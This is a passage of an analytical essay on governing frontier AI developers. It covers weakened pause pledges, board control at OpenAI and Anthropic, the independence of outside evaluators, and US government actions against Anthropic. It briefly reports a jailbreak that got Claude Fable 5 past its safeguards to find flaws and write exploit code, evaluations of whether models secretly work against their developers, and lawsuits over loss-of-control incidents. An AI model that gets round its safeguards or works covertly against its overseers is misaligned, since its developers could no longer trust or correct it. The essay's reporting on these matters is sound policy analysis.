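Changes to companies' written promises are easier to check. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The index also reports that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies gradually abandoned their bans on military use and began seeking defense partnerships. They had several reasons, including patriotic ones, but each change also gave the company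 access to a market that its old rule had excluded.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company must have before it uses or releases a dangerous model. Under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

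Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 framework. The framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. A footnote in Anthropic's policy had contained an exception of this kind since 2024.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise, made in the original 2023 version, to pause training more powerful models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its rivals carried on.

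Kaplan has a point, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the new condition is weakest when a pause would matter most. If five companies adopted it, at most one at a time could be far enough ahead to pause. In a close race none would be, so each could keep going without breaking its own policy.

These clauses also let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. If one of five companies drops an expensive safeguard, the other four can drop theirs too without violating their own policies. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says that companies now plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. His description goes further than OpenAI's 2025 clause, which still ruled out a meaningful increase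 in overall risk. However, only OpenAI would judge whether the risk had meaningfully increased.

The same clauses are one of the better arguments for a binding consortium at level 3. Companies that meant what they wrote are in the Trust regime of the race models, and a pact with inspections would remove their excuse for continuing. The pact would be less effective if each member could still cite a developer outside it, such as one in China, as an excuse.

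Anthropic has repeated this position to investors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement for the company's share offering as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. The 14-day delay it adopted in November is a small exception to its refusal to slow down alone.

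### Who can remove whom

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the business and had no duty to make money for its investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously doubted their legal power to do it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, then offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

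WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired, found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so his return wasn't a clear victory of profit over safety. But employees and a large investor could apply the same pressure in a dispute that was about safety. The five companies in the invented case have only a few days to decide, about as long as it took Altman to get his job back.

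In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, insisted that these directors ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop a release. But nearly all the same people sit on both boards, so in most disputes the Foundation's directors would have to overrule decisions they had made as directors of the business.

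Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates the two groups more clearly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the arrangement in the company's revised prospectus. The trust will have five independent trustees and holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Investors who buy ordinary shares will have the other 49.9%.

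The founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so any four of them can outvote every public investor. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to work through the directors they elect and replace any who refused to act. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In that case, Anthropic's main safeguard could fail much as OpenAI's did in 2023.

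| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | What could defeat the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI until October 2025 | The nonprofit's own board | That board | Employees and Microsoft, as in 2023 |
| OpenAI since then | The OpenAI Foundation | The directors of the business | Employees and investors; also the near-identical boards |
| Anthropic, under its prospectus | The trust for a majority, with the founders' share decisive for the rest | The board | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
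| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes | In practice, nobody without his consent | Zuckerberg's votes |

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake may sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. A hospital that lost its computers to a rogue AI agent could sue for damages, but it couldn't sue to enforce the company's public purpose.

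The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports a warning in the filing that the Founder LLC structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. The structure gives Anthropic more legal freedom to sacrifice profit than most companies have, but it doesn't oblige the founders to do so. If a consortium gave each company one vote, a handful of founders and chief executives would cast most of the votes.

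### Share offerings and cross-holdings

Anthropic's prospectus lists about 245 million ordinary shares for Amodei and at least 241 million for each of the other six founders. If a decision about a pause or release moved the share price by $10, Amodei's holding would gain or lose about $2.45 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so his personal gain or loss might be closer to $490 million, which is still a large stake. Once the company is listed, he will be able to see the effect of such decisions on the share price every day.

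Anthropic also faces pressure from its commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. If the company had to pay that sum evenly over ten years, a three-month halt would cost it about $20 billion in computing power alone. The real loss would be smaller, because Anthropic could use many of the chips to serve customers. But with fixed bills of that size, it needs its sales to keep growing, and new models are the main reason customers spend more.

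Many likely members of a consortium also own stakes in other likely members. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an aicentral newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property through 2032. That share dates from OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, and later investment has probably reduced it. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. The article reports that Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

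Microsoft has financial interests in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), Anthropic agreed in the same deal to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder, and from OpenAI's growth as a shareholder.

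These holdings could distort a consortium's votes. Suppose OpenAI asks permission to release a model that would raise its own value by $10 billion but cost Microsoft $1 billion in lost product business. Microsoft's 27% stake would gain $2.7 billion, leaving the company $1.7 billion ahead. A competitor without shares in OpenAI would only lose money. Microsoft would therefore have a financial reason to vote yes, and the competitor to vote no, regardless of whether the model is safe.

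Cross-holdings can also reduce risk, because in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, companies that share the winner's profits have less reason to cut corners to come first. This makes members easier to restrain at level 3, although the same shares make them worse judges at level 4. A charter could require a member to sit out any vote on a company in which it owns shares or to which it sells large amounts of computing power. The companies have so many of these connections, however, that a five-member body might have only one or two members left to vote.

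### The cartel argument

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would chiefly benefit the companies that propose it. Leading developers spend heavily because any of them could fall behind. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake it. New rules would then impose costs that small companies can't afford. The article compares the inspections in Amodei's plan to the published prices that American railroads once lobbied for, which made it easy to catch a railroad that secretly undercut the others.

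The railroad comparison is a good one, since inspection makes any agreement among rivals easier to enforce, whatever its purpose. Some of the article's other claims don't match the documents:

- The article says METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example, receives part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy among its supporters, though its list is incomplete.
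- It says Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting company, $1 billion over five years. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least that much in building capacity, which isn't a fee of $1 billion.
- It says the companies are "not exactly profitable". thezvi's reading of the registration statement is that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and that its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares.

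Competition from open models strengthens the argument. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Open models often cost less to run, and many come from China. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies began asking for pacing just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks they have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

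The four-month gap also makes pacing alone a strange plan for a cartel. If the leaders each lost 90 days and open developers lost none, the open developers could close most of the gap. The leaders would avoid this only if the rules also bound their rivals, a chip shortage held those rivals back, or open developers depended so heavily on copying the leaders' models that they would slow down too. A regulator who wants to know whether safety or profit motivates a proposal should therefore look closely at the parts that apply to other companies.

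Restrictions on models can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face couldn't get Claude to help analyze an attack on its systems because the model's safeguards limited questions about hacking, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. A consortium that kept such models off the market would have left Hugging Face with fewer ways to respond.

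The companies' defenders can point to OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn, when it stopped work while its rivals carried on. A cartel member profits from slowing down only when its rivals do the same. But OpenAI was also protecting itself. California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI would have been in a worse position in court if it had kept training without any pause.

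Some of the warnings also predate the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic. These dates make it hard to believe that either man invented his fears to sell shares. Their current proposals could still be self-interested, because someone can sincerely fear AI and prefer the remedy that burdens his company least.

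Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. At an AI company, the same person can have both moral and commercial reasons to support pacing. Pacing might still be good policy, as the Sunday laws might have been.

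Commercial interests may affect which regulator a company proposes more than whether it calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress in 2022 to have the smaller and more overworked of two agencies regulate the industry. The columnist suspects OpenAI of something similar for proposing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main federal AI regulator. His complaint that the White House accord never mentions government oversight is a little unfair, since the signatories agreed that its steps might later become law. But he is right that legislators should be warier of the agency an industry recommends than of its request for rules.

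### Who pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators could check the companies' promises, as long as they don't depend on the companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several ways evaluators can lose their independence. They may need repeat contracts from one company, own its shares or hope to work there later. The article cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

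Accenture also does business with the company it will evaluate. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a business group with Accenture to sell its Claude models to other companies, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as an embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

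On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Their minimum standard is that an evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with the company it examines, and Accenture plainly doesn't meet it. An unfavorable report could cost Accenture, Faculty's parent company, far more than the evaluation contract is worth, though this doesn't show that Faculty's staff will hide anything.

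METR comes closer to the standard. It is funded by donations and says that it has never accepted money from AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from the companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company. It still uses large amounts of free computing from the developers, and it can't examine a private model unless the developer gives it access.

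Developers can influence evaluators through access as well as money. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then announced better terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customers' data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

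OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

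thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they still fall short of Altman's promise in September. The rule about employees also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that helped explain the Hugging Face attack, namely what staff had noticed and whom they had told.

At level 2, a consortium could reduce these problems by paying evaluators from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, and guaranteeing them all the same access. The members would still share an interest in mild reports, so people from outside the industry would need to run the fund.

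### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, on October 1, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni heard he was talking too much to outside safety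 organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers say in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI replied on October 9 in a statement that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models easy to monitor. But it didn't say what information the three had mishandled, citing its usual practice of keeping employment matters private.

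Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers have reputations to defend, and OpenAI is facing lawsuits and investigations. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to withdraw from METR. It hasn't done so, and METR was among the assessors it signed up in November. Wang's fear that other employees will now keep quiet is much harder to check.

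Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, it hasn't said publicly which conversations with METR crossed the line, and cautious staff will probably tell evaluators less. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to the right people inside their company, but METR is neither an authority nor part of the company. A consortium could require every member to publish rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and to get an independent review before dismissing anyone over a conversation with one.

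## What host governments can compel

The government of any country where a consortium keeps staff or data centers could give it orders, even if the consortium had independent evaluators and no conflicts of interest. In 2026, the US government twice tried to override Anthropic's decisions about its own models. In February it demanded a model with fewer restrictions, and in June it forced two models off the market. The government could use the same powers against every American member of a consortium.

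### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms governing the military's use of Claude permitted offensive hacking, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

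That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the department used its model.

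On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's contractors, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats contradict each other, because the label is for companies that endanger national security and the act is for companies whose products are needed for it.

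Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network. It said its contract contained similar limits, although the department could use the models for all lawful purposes.

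The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

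The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the other law on September 25 by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she did not think "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers.

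Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court hadn't decided, but Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

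The dispute was about conditions on access, which belong at level 4, and Anthropic kept its conditions but lost a customer. A consortium might have done better. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, which he couldn't have said if all five leading developers had insisted on the same two limits. But an agreement among rivals not to sell to the military on other terms could be an illegal boycott. A government with no other supplier would also have had more reason to carry out its threat of compulsion.

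The government has a good argument that it should make military decisions, because the president is elected and Anthropic is not. Amodei himself accepted that the department makes those decisions. This argument justifies buying from another company, which Judge Lin said the department was free to do, but it doesn't justify trying to ruin a supplier's other business because the supplier said no.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

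Anthropic launched Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the jailbroken model found certain software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

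The two sides give different accounts of what followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as calling the jailbreak grave and saying that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor, known flaws and that other companies' public models could find them too.

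The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export license requirement on one company immediately and in confidence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules cover access to the model. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter itself covered nearly all foreigners. The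 department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training their own models on the answers.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney finds the government's case persuasive because officials can stop a dangerous export first and settle the technical dispute later.

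On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own count, blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke the agreement. The government had therefore gained continuing influence over Anthropic's releases without a new law or a court ruling on the existing one.

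By June 26, before the government lifted the controls, OpenAI had accepted a similar restriction without being ordered to. It limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman complained that the process wasn't "optimal". A company that has seen a rival lose two products in an evening has good reason to comply with a request as if it were an order.

The case also complicates level 1. A test result from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, led to the suspension. If consortium members shared every jailbreak, each would know that another member might take its report to a government. A charter could require members to tell the developer first and give it, say, 72 hours to respond. That would protect members from overreaction, but officials would not learn for three days about a flaw that might be as serious as Sacks thought this one was.

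### The main legal powers

American officials have several ways to direct a frontier developer, and each has limits that courts have barely tested on AI.

| Power | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company and keep its products out of contractors' government work | They can't use it to punish speech, as the California ruling held |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them before others | It may not cover a product the company doesn't sell |
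| Export controls | Require a license to send technology abroad or release it to foreigners at home | Using a model online may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency | The law exempts "informational materials" |
| Secrecy orders | Forbid a company to disclose an invention or a demand for data | Each order covers a particular invention or demand |

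The Defense Production Act of 1950 can protect some agreements among companies from antitrust law, but it is best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first. If a company makes 100 generators a month and the army needs 80, the army gets its 80 before other customers are served. It is much less clear whether the government could require Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage limits. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of those terms. A willful violation can bring up to a year in prison, so an executive would need to be confident in that argument before refusing an order.

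The emergency powers come from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions. The threat behind the emergency must come at least largely from abroad. A president could use the law to try to stop an American developer from serving foreign customers, or to freeze the American assets of a consortium's foreign members. According to Harvard Law Review, the law would have been an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export controls, partly because a model's answers may count as informational materials, which the law generally exempts.

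Secrecy orders are a particular danger to a joint body because a member could be under orders that affect its vote and be unable to tell the other members. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop a patent applicant from disclosing an invention. Other laws let investigators demand customer records or assistance with foreign surveillance, and forbid the company to disclose the demand.

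In the hypothetical five-company case, officials could act within hours. An export letter could stop the owner from showing its test results to foreign members, who would then have to vote without seeing them. Officials could also ignore the legal limits. In April 1952, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court did not rule the seizure illegal until 55 days later.

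### The Chinese state and its developers

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. A Chinese member might therefore need its government's approval before telling an American regulator what one of its agents had done.

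Chinese officials also have influence that doesn't depend on orders. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized the regulators in a speech, and he then stayed out of public view for about three months. The American government also reacted harshly to criticism from Anthropic, but Anthropic could sue, and a judge ruled against the president. No Chinese company could realistically expect such a ruling, so a consortium would have to assume that the Chinese government might control a Chinese member's vote.

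### What happened to SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) is the best precedent for a multinational body of companies under government pressure. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law. It carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't hold money, and it now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. Its members own it and elect its board, while central banks oversee it.

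SWIFT used to store a copy of every message in each of two data centers, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed large quantities of messages from the Virginia center, including records of payments between Europeans that involved no American bank. SWIFT complied and kept the program secret, but it negotiated safeguards. The Treasury could search only for links to terrorism, and SWIFT's own observers could stop a search.

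Newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had violated Belgian data protection law by obeying the US government, though it later closed the case without a penalty. SWIFT then built a center in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to pass through Virginia.

The move gave European governments bargaining power, because the Treasury now needed their help to get those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. Europol, the EU's police agency, had to check each American request. Its data protection supervisors found that it had approved requests too vague to check properly, so this safeguard worked less well than moving the data had.

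SWIFT also had to exclude members. In March 2012, the EU prohibited it from serving Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. American legislators had been threatening to sanction SWIFT if it didn't disconnect them. The banks returned in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program. In 2018, Trump withdrew from that agreement, while the EU still supported it. European law then forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions, but the US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face penalties. That November, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, calling the step regrettable.

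SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it. In 2018 it cut off some Iranian banks under pressure from the United States, even though the EU opposed the American sanctions, because its member banks needed access to dollars. AI developers depend similarly on American chips and cloud services. If Washington gave an order to a consortium based in Geneva, the members might obey to keep their supply of chips, even if no Swiss court would enforce the order.

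### The companies' influence on governments

The companies also put pressure on governments. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. These sums are small for these companies, and lobbying doesn't prove improper influence, since legislators need outside technical advice.

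Election spending is larger. In August 2025, investors and executives committed more than $100 million to launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The money goes to opposing sides, so some of it cancels out. If a consortium's members agreed on what laws they wanted, they could all spend on the same side.

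Governments also come to depend on the companies' systems. While the Defense Department was telling its contractors to stop using Claude, it required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Immediately after the sanctions, officials were still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, and by August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

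Depending on a company can deter a government from enforcing its rules against that company. In June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk said he would retire the SpaceX capsule that carried NASA's astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to replace the capsule. A government that ran its intelligence analysis, cyber defense and tax collection on consortium members' models would find it hard to shut any of them down. It could reduce this risk by buying from several developers and staying able to switch between them, as long as those developers hadn't agreed on common terms.

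### Possible protections

**Members in several countries.** Spreading membership across countries makes it harder for one government to control the vote, but it also lets more governments demand information. SWIFT's Virginia center exposed the whole network's messages to US government demands. If five members in five countries each held every incident report, any of those governments could obtain all the reports. A consortium should therefore spread its votes widely and keep sensitive data in as few places as possible. Most of the leading developers are American, so adding one or two foreign members wouldn't change much unless votes went to countries instead of companies.

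The members could encrypt a stored model and split the key into five shares, so that any three would unlock the model but a government that seized only two would learn nothing about the key. However, if each member held one share and three of the five members were American, the US government could get enough shares from companies in its own jurisdiction.

Even a well-divided key protects a model only in storage, because a data center has to decrypt the weights to run it. The developer that trained the model also starts with a complete copy. Dividing the key could keep a retired or forbidden model locked away, but it wouldn't stop the owner in the hypothetical case, whose system is already running. The host government could also block the arrangement. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, so a letter from the Commerce Department could forbid American members from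 sending weights or keys to foreign custodians.

The members could publish a charter that states which limits they will refuse orders to cross and promises to disclose any government demand. Publishing the limits would make it harder for a government to pressure members quietly. Anthropic's public statements helped it in California, where Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, but did little for it in Washington, where the majority treated Anthropic's restrictions as evidence of risk. The promise to disclose demands would fail whenever a secrecy law applied. Members could agree to report regularly that they had received no secret orders and to stop reporting if one arrived, though a court might treat the silence as a disclosure.

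Governments could give a consortium legal immunity by treaty, as they did for the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own. The countries that signed the treaty can't seize the bank's property. SWIFT has no such protection because it is an ordinary Belgian company.

Immunity doesn't help if a government captures a member. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank, under German duress, told the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the formally valid instruction. An AI treaty would need a rule that suspends a member's vote when the member appears to be acting under duress, and someone the other members trust to decide when that is the case. States would also ask for a say in return for immunity, so companies probably wouldn't run a treaty-protected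 consortium alone.

### Oversight and capture

Defenders of state control can reply that a consortium should not be independent of governments, because a legitimate government ought to restrain power over a decisive system, and a body that could ignore every court and legislature would dominate everyone else. Amodei accepts much of this argument. Rozenshtein notes that days before the Fable letter, Amodei was already calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

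The reply holds for control that is lawful and accountable. An order is more likely to be oversight if a legislature created the power, officials apply a published standard to every developer, the company can see and answer the evidence, and an independent judge can review the order quickly. It is closer to capture if officials use a power meant for another purpose, single out a critic, or trade relief for promises that no law requires.

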